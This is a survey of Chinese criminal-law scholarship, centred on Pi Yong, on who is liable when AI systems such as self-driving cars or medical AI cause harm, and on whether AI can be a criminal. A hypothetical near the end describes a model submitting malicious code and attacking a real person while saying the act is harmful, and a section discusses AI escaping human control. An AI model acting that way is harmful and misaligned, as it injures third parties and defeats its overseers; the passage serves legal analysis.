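# Pi Yong on criminal liability for harm caused by artificial intelligence in Chinese law

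## Pi Yong's work and the Chinese criminal law it builds on

Pi Yong (皮勇), a professor of criminal law at Tongji University in Shanghai, holds that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a product that people design, make and use, and can never be a criminal. Pi argues that the existing offences in Chinese law fit AI accidents badly, because a self-driving car under its own control may kill someone when there is nobody a court could properly convict. Pi proposes making the producer, the company that makes the system and its algorithms, responsible for safety both before and after sale, and criminally punishing producers that refuse this responsibility.

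Pi (2022), in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任* ("On the Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer's Criminal Liability"), set out this position at length for one kind of AI product, the self-driving car. The argument draws on the general rules of Chinese criminal law and on a set of offences that the legislature wrote for the internet.

### From electronics to criminal law

Pi studied engineering before law. The staff page at Tongji University lists a first degree in communications and electronic engineering from Wuhan University (1995), a master's in radio electronics from Sun Yat-sen University (1998) and a doctorate in criminal law from Wuhan (2001). Pi then worked at Wuhan until December 2020. During that time, Pi also held a postdoctoral post at Renmin University (2003 to 2005) and was a visiting scholar at the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg, Germany (September 2010 to October 2011).

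The engineering and the German connection both matter for Pi's later work. Pi's argument about self-driving cars relies on the technical premise that software which keeps learning on the road is no longer the software that left the factory. Many of the scholars Pi argues with are German, including Thomas Weigend and Eric Hilgendorf, whose theories Chinese writers had already brought into the debate about cars.

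Pi wrote about cybercrime before turning to AI. In a paper hosted by the Council of Europe, Pi compared Articles 285 to 287 of China's Criminal Law, the core provisions on computer crime, with the Council's Convention on Cybercrime. In *New China Criminal Legislations in the Progress of Harmonization of Criminal Legislation*, Pi (2011) described how late cybercrime reached China. The internet arrived there in 1994, and the few computer crimes before that mostly involved machines with no network connection.

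Pi's main writings on AI are three articles. The first, "Basic Issues of Criminal Rule of Law for Artificial Intelligence" (人工智能刑事法治的基本问题), appeared in the journal 比较法研究 (no. 5 of 2018) and covers AI in general, including its status in criminal law. A year earlier, the State Council, China's cabinet, published an AI development plan that called for faster work on safety rules for self-driving cars. Pi later cited that plan as a reason to involve criminal law.

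The second article, *On the Criminal Law Issues of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Pi, 2021), began from the premise that medical AI cannot fully replace doctors and cannot independently perform a medical act or commit a medical crime. Responsibility therefore stays with the doctor. Pi argued that doctors should check the system's recommendations and supervise its operation, but that courts should not judge them by the standard for ordinary instruments, because doctors have trouble foreseeing and reducing the system's risks. Doctors also need clear limits on what they must explain to patients about its use. The third article, published in 比较法研究 in 2022, concerned self-driving cars, where the focus shifts from the human professional to the producer as automation increases.

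### The rules a Chinese court works with

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, adopted the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* in 1979, revised it in 1997 and has amended it many times since. Under Article 3, a court may convict only for an act that a statute explicitly makes a crime. If no existing offence covers a new kind of harm, the judge must acquit, however serious the harm, and leave it to the legislature to fill the gap. Pi spends much of the argument checking whether AI accidents meet each element of existing offences, and finds that at least one is missing.

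Article 13 also provides that an act is not a crime if its circumstances are clearly minor and its harm is not serious. Individual offences often set a similar threshold by requiring "serious circumstances" or "serious consequences". Regulators can deal with lesser breaches of the same rules by administrative means.

Chinese criminal law recognises two kinds of offender: natural persons, and entities such as companies and public institutions. A natural person is normally liable from the age of 16, but from 14 for a short list of grave crimes, and from 12 for certain killings and maimings with the approval of the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the top prosecuting body. A person whom mental illness leaves unable to understand that an act is wrong, or to control it, is not criminally liable. An entity such as a carmaker can commit only those crimes that a statute defines as crimes for entities,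 however badly it behaves. If it is convicted, the court fines it and usually also punishes the managers and staff directly responsible.

Guilt then depends on the person's state of mind. Under Article 14, a person acts intentionally if they clearly know that their act will cause harm to society and either hope for that result or allow it to happen. Under Article 15, a person is negligent if they should have foreseen the harm but carelessly failed to, or if they foresaw it but wrongly trusted that it could be avoided. Suppose a carmaker's engineers learn that a braking program sometimes misses pedestrians. If they ship it and accept the deaths, they act intentionally. If they ship it in the mistaken belief that a later patch will arrive in time, they are negligent in the second way. Engineers who missed the fault because they never ran the obvious test are negligent in the first way. If nobody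 could have foreseen the fault, Article 16 applies and there is no crime.

Pi's work returns repeatedly to two features of negligence. First, negligence is punishable only where a statute specifically provides for it. Second, doctrine requires that a negligent offender had a duty of care, meaning a duty to foresee and avoid the harmful result, and was able to meet it. Pi insists on keeping the duty and the ability separate, because a legislature can impose a duty on the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car even if that person lacks the reflexes to carry it out.

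The general part of the code has no article that defines causation, and scholars work it out from theory. Pi borrows the concept of overriding causation (凌驾因果关系) from a German textbook, under which a later development can take over the course of events so thoroughly that the earlier act no longer counts as the cause in law. Pi applies this to a car whose software changes itself after delivery. The producer cannot control what the car learns on the road, and that learning can come between manufacture and the crash. Pi reaches the opposite result for the routines that handle emergencies, because a car meets too few emergencies to learn from them and the producer must write those routines in advance.

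Failing to act can also be a crime if the person had a legal duty to act. Pi distinguishes norms that prohibit from norms that command. A driver who causes a crash by breaking traffic rules violates a prohibition, while a test operator in a self-driving car who does not take over violates a command to step in and prevent harm. The source of such commands is disputed. Some Chinese scholars accept a car's purchase contract as a source, reasoning that a buyer who accepts the maker's conditions accepts the duties in them. Pi rejects this because negligent crimes are the exception, so laws, regulations and official rules must set the duties behind them. A contract would also let a producer pass its own risk to the customer by adding a clause. Pi's position seems right for the buyer, but it also requires a statutory basis for any duty the producer is to bear, and existing law supplies little for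 the period after sale.

Article 21 provides a defence of necessity for a person who has no choice but to cause harm to avert a present danger. A person who exceeds the necessary limit is liable but receives a lighter punishment or none.

All these rules rest on the idea that criminal law should be used only where milder measures are not enough. Several of the scholars Pi cites conclude that compensation and compulsory insurance, not criminal law, should deal with self-driving accidents, at least for now. Pi disagrees because he thinks financial liability alone will not make producers work hard enough on safety. The article's example is the Ford Pinto, an American car whose fuel tank could explode in some collisions. Ford calculated that a recall would cost far more than damages and repairs, and decided against one. This single case from the last century shows that a company can reason this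 way, but not how often companies do or whether heavier damages would have changed Ford's decision.

### An offence for internet companies

Pi proposes making it a crime for AI producers to refuse to perform a safety management duty where the circumstances are serious. The wording closely follows an existing offence, refusal to perform information network security management duties (拒不履行信息网络安全管理义务罪), which the legislature added to the Criminal Law as Article 286-1 in the Ninth Amendment of August 2015. The amendment also created two other network offences.

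Article 286-1 applies only to network service providers, a term it does not define. Chen Hongbing (2019), in *网络服务商的刑事责任边界* ("The Boundary of Criminal Liability of Internet Service Providers"), distinguishes companies that provide access or transmission, those that cache data, those that store it, and those that help users find it through search or links. Chen Jiemiao and Dong Jie (2017), in *论信息网络犯罪的适用* ("The Application of the Theory of Information Network Crime"), would limit the term to internet service providers in the narrow sense. A carmaker does not easily fit any of these readings. Given the rule in Article 3, this helps to explain why Pi asks for a new offence instead of a broad reading of Article 286-1.

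The provider must have failed to perform a security management duty set by a law or an administrative regulation. The Criminal Law doesn't list these duties, so the content of the crime depends on other legislation. Zou (2020), in *On the Information Network Security Management Obligations of Network Service Providers*, points out that defining the scope of the duty therefore sets the boundary of punishment. Chen Hongbing favors a narrow scope, under which providers have no general duty to monitor what users post. They must remove unlawful material under civil and administrative law once they have notice of it, and face criminal liability only in exceptional cases. Chen also worries that companies such as Tencent already block and delete private messages at will, restricting users' freedom of speech.

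By contrast, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (2026), a draft law on preventing and controlling cybercrime, would place duties on telecommunications and financial companies as well as internet providers. It would give the police ministry the lead role and cover foreign organisations that serve users in China. If the draft becomes law, the duties behind Article 286-1 could grow without any change to the article.

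A breach of duty becomes a crime only if a regulator orders the provider to take corrective measures and the provider refuses. This makes the offence comparatively mild, because the company is warned before it can be prosecuted. Because of the order, prosecutors also avoid a difficult argument over what the company should have foreseen. But officials and judges may treat a shortfall in compliance as refusal without asking whether the order rested on a real duty, whether the company could comply and whether it caused the harm. *论信息网络安全管理义务的刑法评价及类型化展开*, an article on how to classify these duties, describes this as a tendency in platform cases.

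Refusal must also lead to one of the outcomes listed in the article: unlawful information spreads on a large scale, user information leaks with serious consequences, evidence in a criminal case is lost in serious circumstances, or there are "other serious circumstances". The last is open-ended, which weakens the limits set by the other three.

The maximum penalty is three years' imprisonment. A court may instead order short-term custody or non-custodial correction, and may add a fine or impose only a fine. If the offender is a company, the court fines it and punishes the people directly responsible. If the same conduct is also a more serious crime, the provision for that crime applies.

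Chinese scholars disagree about whether this is a good way to use criminal law. *积极义务、犯罪化与信息网络犯罪治理* (2024), an article on positive duties and criminalisation, accepts that placing active duties on providers is a rational choice for the state at present, but argues that a breach does not automatically deserve punishment. It recommends keeping the duties to a minimum, because broad duties to cooperate in effect give law enforcement powers to private companies. This objection also has some force for AI producers, but it is weaker in one respect, because an internet platform polices what its users do, whereas a carmaker would be looking after a machine it made.

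### Pi on the new network offences

In *Legislation on the New Types of Cybercrime and Its Application*, Pi (2019) defended the legislature's decision to create new crimes for the internet as a legitimate response to a change in crime itself. The paper is the English counterpart of an article in 中国社会科学 (no. 10 of 2018). Scholars had tried to explain the new offences through older doctrines, treating them as punishable preparation for some other crime or as a form of complicity in it. Pi argued that neither approach could explain the offences consistently.

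Pi also criticized the provisions, arguing that courts seldom invoked them because the clauses on "circumstances" were elastic and the criteria for applying them unclear, and that the range of criminal conduct had grown too wide. Pi wanted judicial rules that would narrow the elements of each crime and sort the vague "circumstances" into defined categories. Any later proposal for a crime of refusing safety duties "in serious circumstances" also has to define its elements narrowly and specify which circumstances count.

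Pi's best-known idea from this work concerns a different offence in the 2015 package, assisting criminal activity on information networks. Deng Jinting (2019), in *网络空间中犯罪帮助行为的类型化* ("A Typology of Acts of Criminal Assistance in Cyberspace"), illustrates it by comparing help given offline and online. Someone who helps ten thieves each steal one cheap bicycle commits no crime under the ordinary rules, because none of the thefts is serious enough to be a crime. Online, the same helper may serve ten thousand people, or several million. Pi argues that quantity can add up to a crime (积量构罪), because each act of help does little damage but the total is serious enough to punish the helper independently.

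Deng accepts this in part. Large volume can justify punishment, but only if there are enough underlying unlawful acts to add together, and the threshold should be high. Court judgments give this caution some support. Deng collected 104 first-instance judgments on two offences of online assistance, all that were available in a legal database in September 2018. In 77 of them, the court either did not mention the person who committed the underlying crime or left that person's identity unclear. Only 21 of the 104 concerned the assisting offence of 2015, which fits Pi's remark at the time that courts seldom used the new provisions.

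## Why Pi Yong holds that an AI system cannot be a criminal

Pi rejects the argument of several Chinese scholars that an AI system could one day be a subject of criminal responsibility, meaning a being or body that the law can convict and punish. The Criminal Law recognises two kinds of offender, natural persons and entities, and these scholars want to add a third. The rest of Pi's theory depends on rejecting their argument. If a self-driving car cannot be guilty, a court dealing with a death on the road has to trace the causes back to the people and companies behind the car.

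### Liu Xianquan's case for a third kind of offender

Liu Xianquan, a professor at the East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai, made the case at length in *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷* ("Changes in Criminal Responsibility in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", 2019), the Japanese translation of a Chinese article. Liu divides machines into ordinary robots, weak AI and strong AI.

Ordinary robots carry out a fixed program. The main example is a cash machine, which can check a card and a password but has no other mental ability. Weak AI, such as a self-driving car or a program that plays Go, learns from data but still pursues goals that people set. Strong AI would make decisions and act on them from its own consciousness and will. Liu Xianquan puts the "human" share of an ordinary robot at 10 to 30 percent, that of weak AI at 50 to 70 percent and that of strong AI at 90 percent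 or more. The article offers no way to measure these shares, but they reflect the idea that people lose control over what machines do as the machines gain it, and that responsibility should shift accordingly.

Liu Xianquan and Pi agree that ordinary robots and weak AI are tools, and that only people can be held responsible for the harm those tools cause. They disagree about strong AI, which Liu Xianquan accepts did not exist when the article appeared.

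The argument starts from the premise that criminal responsibility requires both recognition, the ability to understand the nature and consequences of an act, and control, the ability to choose whether to do it. Chinese law already excuses people whose mental illness deprives them of either. A strong AI would observe events through its sensors, judge them by the moral and legal norms in its program, and decide what to do. If it then caused serious harm by acting on its own will, outside the limits of its design, it would meet the conditions for holding a human being criminally responsible.

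Liu Renwen (2020), in *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属* ("Criminal Risks of Intelligent Agents and the Attribution of Responsibility"), opposes criminal status for AI but concedes that convicting the developer instead might be unjust. A careful developer may meet every reasonable product standard and still be unable to foresee what a learning system will do. Punishing that developer would breach the principle that people answer only for their own blameworthy acts. Advocates of AI responsibility want to fill the gap in liability that this leaves.

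They also cite the company as a precedent. The 1979 criminal code did not treat entities as offenders until it was revised in 1997. Liu Xianquan argues that a strong AI would be closer to a human being than a company is, because it would be an individual with a will, whereas a company has no mind of its own, only its members' collective will. Opponents object that the state cannot imprison or execute a program. Liu replies that it cannot imprison a company either, and that the legislature solved this by fining the company and punishing the people responsible. On this view, lawmakers identify the crime first and then design penalties to fit the offender.

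The proposed penalties for a system without a body are deleting the data it needs to commit crimes, rewriting its program to bring it back under human control, and deleting the program entirely. Liu Xianquan compares deleting the data to cutting off a murderer's hands, and deleting the program to execution. A robot with a body could have its movements restricted or be confined while technicians load ethical and legal norms into it. If this failed, the state could destroy the robot. If later laws give robots property or political rights, courts could take those away too.

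Liu Xianquan argues for preparing in advance because legislation is slow, and people may no longer be able to regulate strong AI if it arrives before they are ready. If it never arrives, the lawyers will only have worried needlessly. This is a fair reason to prepare, but it does not show that criminal trials for machines are the right preparation. The foreign precedents in the article give little support for such trials either. A 2016 proposal in the European Parliament would have made "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause, which is a matter of compensation. Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia had nothing to do with guilt, and Liu Xianquan admits that Sophia was nowhere near having a will.

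Liu Xianquan (2024), in *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* ("The Development of Generative AI and the Emergence of Capacity for Criminal Responsibility"), extended the theory to systems such as ChatGPT. Liu still classes them as weak AI, but argues that four facts do not rule out responsibility: they are not human, they are not alive, they have no brain, and existing penalties do not suit them. Liu then suggests that such systems, like people, may be subject both to natural laws of cause and effect and to moral laws that a free being gives itself, and presumes from this that they may have free will. This last step is weak, because even if all four objections fail, Liu still has to show that a system follows a moral law, and the possibility that it does is not evidence.

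Courts never prove that a human defendant has free will, and the German scholar Eric Hilgendorf regards human freedom as a fiction that the state needs. If so, lawyers could extend the concepts of action and guilt to machines when there is a practical need, without first settling what a will is. This argument is harder to answer than the claim that machines are free, because it makes the question one of policy. Pi's objections are also mostly about policy.

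### Pi's argument from human control

Pi briefly discusses the question in the 2022 article on self-driving cars, citing the 2018 article for the two central points. The first is that people develop AI to use its abilities. Pi concludes that they will never allow it to form a consciousness and will that are free and beyond human control, and then compete with them for interests and for power over society. This argument concerns what people will tolerate and leaves open whether such a machine is technically possible.

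Second, Pi finds it absurd to give an AI system legal status, wait for it to "commit" a crime, and only then use criminal law to stop it from offending again. A society that fears such a machine enough to write penalties for it should prevent the machine from being created.

Liu Renwen uses this to argue against the proposed penalties. If rewriting a program makes the system safe, its designers should have written it that way from the start. And if the system has escaped human control, people may be unable to delete or destroy it. A defender of Liu Xianquan could rightly reply that designers cannot foresee every fault, so correcting one after an accident is still worthwhile. But a company can repair a faulty product without a criminal conviction.

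Pi also compares even a Level 5 car, which drives itself everywhere, to a fine horse bred for transport. The comparison is useful because a horse perceives its surroundings, makes choices and sometimes ignores its rider, yet modern law does not prosecute it. Independence and unpredictability are therefore not enough to make something an offender.

Pi made the same point about animals in general in the 2018 article. In a passage that Liu Renwen quotes, Pi observed that domestic and wild animals also have the capacities of recognition and control but cannot commit crimes. Pi concluded that the law must mean more than a biological ability. It must mean a capacity tied to the norms of human society, and it should exclude animals and other non-human creations. Liu Renwen adopts the passage and draws from it the general rule that the two capacities are necessary but not sufficient for criminal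 responsibility.

This is Pi's best answer to Liu Xianquan, who argues that the two capacities are enough. But while a horse cannot learn what theft is, a future machine might understand social norms well, and the comparison with animals would then no longer exclude it. Pi could still exclude it by ruling out non-human creations as such, but that is a decision about whom criminal law is for.

Pi next objects that a self-driving car cannot logically be both the party that guards against a risk and the thing guarded against. This is less convincing, because human drivers are a danger to others and also have a duty to prevent that danger, and criminal law addresses them in both roles. The objection holds only if one already assumes that the car is a mere thing, which is the point in dispute. It makes more sense as a practical warning, since a faulty control system is a poor safeguard against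 its own faults.

Finally, quoting an article by Ye Liangfang and Ma Luyao, Pi warns that treating AI as an offender would worsen "organised irresponsibility", a term from the sociology of risk for arrangements in which many people help create a danger and none of them has to answer for it. A carmaker, for example, would benefit if a trial ended with the deletion of a program. Liu Xianquan's theory does not require this result, because courts would convict any developers or users who took part in the crime as well as the machine. But criminal status for AI matters most where the machine acted alone, and a producer would then have a strong incentive to argue that it did.

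### Other routes to the same conclusion

Pi's reasons would still apply if machines became conscious, which Ye Liangfang, a law professor at Zhejiang University, argues will never happen. Ye (2019), in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is Artificial Intelligence a Qualified Subject of Criminal Responsibility?"), criticises writers whose only reason for denying that AI can be criminally responsible is that today's systems are too primitive. Ye objects that they answer a claim about strong AI with facts about weak AI, and leave open that a better machine could be guilty. Ye wants to rule out criminal responsibility for future systems too.

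Ye gives three grounds. The first is that machines perform well only in single fields, lack common sense and cannot discover anything new. This ground is weaker now, because general-purpose models work across many fields and produce original mathematics. The second is that a machine can neither develop consciousness by itself nor receive it from outside, because human consciousness forms as a person grows up among other people. Ye also admits that scientists know very little about how consciousness arises. That is a good reason to doubt any confident claim about whether machines will be conscious, including the claim that they never can be.

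The third ground concerns punishment and has held up better. Ye draws on Jeremy Bentham and the German jurist Feuerbach, who held that a penalty deters because its pain outweighs the pleasure of the crime. A machine feels neither pain nor pleasure, so deleting its data cannot deter it. Some writers answer that European courts once tried animals. More than two hundred cases are recorded between the ninth and nineteenth centuries, including the prosecution of rats in 1522 for eating barley. Ye replies that the animals could not connect the trial with what they had done, and that reviving the practice would be a step backwards.

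Ye also rejects the comparison with companies. People make a company's decisions, and a fine affects its shareholders, which gives them a reason to improve its management. When a machine chooses an act entirely by itself, no human mind is involved in the choice. A system could conceivably change its behaviour to avoid deletion without feeling anything, so a threat might have some effect on it. On Ye's account, blaming it would still be pointless because it could not understand the reproach.

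Liu Yanhong (2019), a law professor at Southeast University in Nanjing, argues in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in AI Legal Research") that the legal personality of AI is a false problem and that scholars should not be debating it. Many of the supposed cases involve no AI. The machine that killed a worker at a Volkswagen factory in Germany in 2015 was ordinary automated equipment, and the robot Sophia's citizenship was a publicity stunt. Repair shops delete data and modify programs every day, concerned only with whether the repair works, and calling the same operation a punishment adds nothing. Liu also points out that planning for strong AI is paradoxical, because a machine more intelligent than people and free of their control would have no reason to accept the laws that today's scholars write for it.

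Liu Renwen objects that the risks are real, and lists deaths involving Tesla and Uber cars. In this view, whether the law should respond with punishment or something else is a question about the remedy, not about whether the problem exists. Liu Renwen and Liu Yanhong are partly arguing about different risks. The accidents show that existing systems can kill, which Liu Yanhong does not deny, but they are not evidence that a machine with its own will is coming.

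Pi cannot fully accept Liu Yanhong's criticism. Both treat AI as a product, but Liu believes that AI only requires lawyers to apply the basic doctrines of law, unchanged, in new settings, while Pi believes that existing offences leave a gap that only new legislation can close. Pi's view is closer to that of Yu Chong, who complains of "science-fiction criminal law" in *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路* ("Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Criminal Law from the Perspective of Criminal Compliance") and wants the law to judge what developers do.

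Feng Wenjie and Li Yongsheng (2020), in *AI刑事责任主体否定论的法理与哲理证成* ("The Jurisprudential and Philosophical Proof of the Negative Theory of AI Criminal Responsibility"), also deny that either weak or strong AI can bear criminal responsibility, but they say that earlier opponents ignored the specific context in which advocates make their claim. That criticism also applies to Pi's short treatment. Liu Xianquan asks what the law should do if a machine acquires a will, and Pi mainly answers that people will not allow that to happen.

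### If a system escapes control anyway

"People will not allow it" is a sound aim for policy but an unreliable prediction, and Pi's own work gives reasons to doubt it. In Pi's example, Ford left a fuel tank unrepaired to save money. A company willing to do that might also release an AI system it could not fully control. The self-learning cars Pi discusses have no will, but they show that people may put machines into use before they can control them.

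Pi's theory can still deal with such a failure, with an addition from Liu Renwen. The state would punish the people who wrongly let the system escape and use preventive measures against the machine. Criminal law in some traditions allows such measures against dangerous people or objects, based on future danger and without a finding of guilt. If evidence showed that a system had seriously harmed people and would go on doing so, a judicial body could hear technical experts and order the danger removed. The order might delete the same program as Liu Xianquan's death penalty would, but nobody would have to pretend that the program deserved it or prove that it had a will. However, there would be some deaths for which no one was to blame, as there already are in law when accidents are unforeseeable.

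Liu Xianquan's test is ambiguous. Acting "outside the program" could mean doing something the designers did not intend, but then every serious software fault would qualify, including those of weak AI. It could also mean doing something that the code and training could not produce, but then it is hard to see how any machine could ever qualify. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began producing offensive messages on its first day because of what users had fed it. Its makers did not intend this, but it can be explained without supposing that Tay had a will.

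A hypothetical case is harder to dismiss. Suppose that developers are testing a model and it submits malicious code to a real software project. They run the test again and tell the model that its target is a real, unrelated person. The model attacks as before, although when they ask it separately, it answers that attacking would be harmful.

That answer would look something like recognition. Evidence of control would be much weaker, since the model's ability to label the act as harmful did not visibly change what it did. The model may have chosen to do wrong, or the processes behind its answers may have little influence on its actions, and a court could not tell which from the behaviour alone. If the developers had also switched off the model's safeguards for the test, an investigator following Pi would examine the human decisions first.

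Some younger scholars no longer accept that the law must treat AI as either an offender or a tool. Wu Yisen (2025), in *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径* ("The Behavioral Subject Theory Approach to Liability Attribution for AI-Related Crimes"), argues that Liu Xianquan's side cannot determine when its theory should start to apply, and that the tool theory cannot fully account for AI's autonomy. Wu proposes that the law treat some AI systems as capable of acting but not of bearing guilt. Their conduct would count as an act if it were socially equivalent to a human act, and courts could then use the rules on joint crime to decide which people are responsible for it.

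Wu's proposal keeps Pi's conclusion that no court should punish a machine, but it would call other parts of Pi's theory into question. For instance, Pi refuses to treat the person in the driving seat as a negligent supervisor, partly because that doctrine requires a supervised party who acts wrongly, and a car is not a party.

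## Who can be convicted under existing law when an AI system causes harm

Suppose a man called Lin switches on the automatic mode of his car on a city road at dusk. A woman in dark clothes crosses ahead. The car classifies her as a shadow, neither brakes nor gives a warning, and kills her. Lin is reading messages and never touches the wheel.

At Level 3 of driving automation, a car drives itself in set conditions, but a human must be ready to take over. At Level 4, no human needs to be ready to take over in those conditions, so Lin would not have had to stay alert. Pi rules out convicting the car, which leaves Lin and the producer. On Pi's reading of existing law, the producer cannot be convicted at either level, and Lin cannot be convicted at Level 4. Whether Lin can be convicted at Level 3 is less clear.

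### The producer

The obvious charge after a fatal crash is the traffic casualty offence (交通肇事罪) in Article 133 of the Criminal Law. It applies to a person who negligently causes a serious accident by breaking traffic regulations. The maximum sentence is normally three years, with heavier penalties for offenders who flee. Some Chinese scholars would extend the offence to carmakers. Pi objects that a carmaker does not drive or use the car, so it neither breaks a traffic regulation nor directly endangers traffic. Article 133 also does not cover entities, so a court could not convict the company itself even if it treated making a car as a kind of driving.

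The substandard product offence (生产、销售不符合安全标准的产品罪) in Article 146 seems to fit better because it concerns making and selling, but the prosecution needs a safety standard that the car failed to meet, and when Pi wrote there was none for fully self-driving cars. Pi thinks self-driving cars could still be defective under the Product Quality Law, which has a wider test of whether a product poses an unreasonable danger. Engineers already know that recognition software struggles in very bright or very dim light, so a producer cannot plead that science was unable to discover the defect. In Pi's view, however, such a defect is not enough for a conviction under Article 146 without a safety standard. Pi also treats the offence as an intentional one, so it does not cover a producer that was merely careless.

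Pi thinks that writing a standard would not solve the problem. A strict standard would delay the technology, which conflicts with the state's strategy. If the standard were lax, it would amount to a licence to kill, because a company that met it could treat compensation for deaths as a business cost, as Ford did with the Pinto. Regulators may also settle for general principles that are too vague to apply to a particular crash, because Level 4 and 5 self-driving cars take a long time to develop and test.

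Even a well-judged standard covers the car only as it leaves the factory. If Lin's car has been learning on the road for a year, Pi would say that what it learned may have become the overriding cause of the death. Pi cites a suggestion in a European Parliament report that the longer a robot is trained, the more responsibility its trainer should bear. The producer could disable learning and send out regular updates instead, but Pi expects this to slow the technology's development and leave the problem of standards unsolved.

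The causal argument is the weakest part of this analysis. A producer that sells a car able to rewrite its own driving rules chooses to do so before the sale, knowing that the car may learn badly. Yu Runzhi (2024), in *人工智能自主决策介入结果发生的因果流程的刑事归责* ("Criminal Liability for AI Autonomous Decision-Making Intervention in Infringement Processes"), argues that an AI system's own decision does not legally break the causal link between the human conduct behind it and the harm. On this account, a court has to find a basic factual connection between the two after the event, but does not need a complete explanation of the model. If the logs showed that Lin's car had stopped recognising dark clothing because of what it learned on badly lit streets, the decision to leave learning switched on would still be a cause of the death.

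Pi's point about missing standards is also dated. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported that the industry ministry released a mandatory national safety standard for these systems in August 2026. Prosecutors can now measure a car against that standard. But Pi's worry about lax standards now matters more, because a producer can point to its compliance.

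### The person in the driving seat

Three theories would make Lin guilty at Level 3, and Pi rejects all of them.

One view treats Lin and the car as joint drivers. It draws on a US Department of Transportation document that widened the term "driver" to include automated systems but left the person who switches the system on ultimately responsible. Pi replies that Chinese traffic law does not recognise a machine as a driver, and that Lin was not driving either, because driving is active control and he failed to act. Pi argues that calling this failure driving would blame Lin for imperfect technology. The Chinese standard on levels of automation calls a person in his position a fallback user, who becomes a driver only on taking over.

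Another theory treats Lin as the sole driver, as Beijing's road-test rules treat test operators. Pi accepts this where the operator had already taken control on a public road, but not where the car was still driving itself. Crashes on closed test sites fall outside the traffic casualty offence, which covers only places under public traffic management.

The last theory holds that Lin negligently supervised the car. Pi objects that, in law, a car is not a party anyone can supervise. Pi also points out that this form of negligence was designed for managers far from the accident, and it accepts vaguer foresight because they cannot foresee the particular harm. Lin, however, was at the scene and could have seen the woman by looking up.

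Pi argues that Lin could usually have responded if the car had alerted him in time. Without an alert, he would have had to notice that the car was about to fail, which Pi thinks is unrealistic because the system does not reason as a human driver does. Lin could only ask whether he himself would have braked by now. If he took over whenever the answer was yes, he would keep interrupting the car when it was working properly, and the automatic mode would be of little use.

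Taking over is also harder than ordinary driving. A driver normally starts from a standstill and has time to assess the road, whereas Lin would take control of a moving car just as it ran into trouble. Pi compares this to taking the reins from a coachman who is about to faint. Pi therefore objects to rules that require people to take over "immediately", and would let a person who feels unable to do so wait until the car has stopped. If Lin took over and could not prevent the crash, Pi would treat the crash as beyond Lin's control. If Lin made it worse, he would be liable for the additional harm, with a lighter penalty because he acted in a panic.

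Pi's results for the person in the driving seat are as follows.

| Situation | Criminal liability |
|---|---|
| Level 3, no takeover, and traffic law imposes no duty to take over | Not the traffic casualty offence, but possibly negligently causing death or serious injury |
| Level 3, no takeover, and traffic law imposes the duty | The traffic casualty offence, within the limits of the person's ability |
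| Level 4, no takeover | None |
| Level 3 or 4, after choosing to take over | The same as for an ordinary driver |
| Level 5 | None; the car may not even have a driving seat |

The first of these results does not fit the rest of Pi's argument. Negligently causing death also requires a duty of care, which Pi insists must come from laws or official rules. Test operators have such a duty because 2018 regulations required them to monitor the car constantly and be ready to take over. Lin is a private owner with only a sales contract, which Pi refuses to count as a source of duty. On Pi's premises, Lin should go free at Level 3 as well, unless traffic law gives him a duty.

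In *論自動駕駛汽車使用者的刑事責任* ("On the Criminal Responsibility of Users of Autonomous Vehicles"), Zhou Mingchuan (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, calls Pi's position too absolute. Zhou Mingchuan argues that the car is always the user's tool and that the user must deal with any danger it creates. On this view, if Lin sees a child run into the road, notices that the car is not slowing and does nothing, he may be guilty of intentional homicide even at Level 4. He would also have to help anyone the car injured, even if the crash was not his fault.

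The example of the child is a good objection to Pi's flat "none" for Level 4, since Pi considers only negligence and Lin knowingly lets someone die. But accepting the objection would give users an odd incentive not to watch the road, because only those who watch would risk prosecution. Zhou Mingchuan recognizes this and wants the law to require every user to watch the road closely. That would remove most of the benefit of a Level 4 car, and the need for a new law suggests that no such general duty exists yet.

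A 2018 crash shows how much an operator's liability can depend on a duty to watch the road. In March of that year, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Zhou Mingchuan, the system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, delayed emergency braking for a second to check for a false alarm, and alerted the operator with 0.2 seconds left. Nobody can take over a car in that time. The prosecutor nevertheless saw the operator's inattention as the main cause, because she had been watching a show on her phone and could have spotted the woman earlier. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Pi would see blaming the operator as a clear case of making a person bear the risk of a machine's design.

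### Doctors who use AI

The person responsible is easier to identify in medicine. If a program misses a tumour on a scan and the doctor sends the patient home, the doctor has made a medical decision, whereas Lin only failed to interrupt what the car was doing. Article 335 of the Criminal Law already punishes medical staff whose serious irresponsibility causes a patient's death or grave damage to their health.

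To decide how careful the doctor must be, Pi rejects the standard for ordinary instruments and asks what a reasonable doctor would do when checking the program's advice. The patient must also learn enough about the program to give informed consent. A doctor can hardly explain a program that nobody in the hospital understands, so Pi wants to change how patients obtain medical information and to limit the doctor's duty to explain.

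This works while the doctor has the time and skill to disagree with the program. As programs become better than doctors at a task, a doctor who overrules them will often be wrong, so checking their advice will become more like Lin's problem. For now, the two cases remain different on Pi's premise that medical AI cannot fully replace doctors.

### Whether negligence law already covers the producer

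Chinese law also has general offences of negligently causing death (Article 233) and serious injury (Article 235), which are not limited to traffic or products. If courts can apply them to the people who designed Lin's car, the gap Pi describes is much smaller.

In *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责* ("Criminal Liability for Traffic Accidents Caused by Autonomous Vehicles"), Wei Chao (2024), a lecturer at Soochow University, argues that producers can be guilty of negligence. Wei considers Level 5 cars that kill someone while operating as programmed, excluding malfunctions, hacking and misuse. The producer is at fault if the death resulted from a design defect, meaning a danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. Wei thinks users like Lin help cause the crash, since they start the car and choose the time and route. But they are normally innocent, because they are entitled to trust the producer's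 promise that the car obeys traffic rules.

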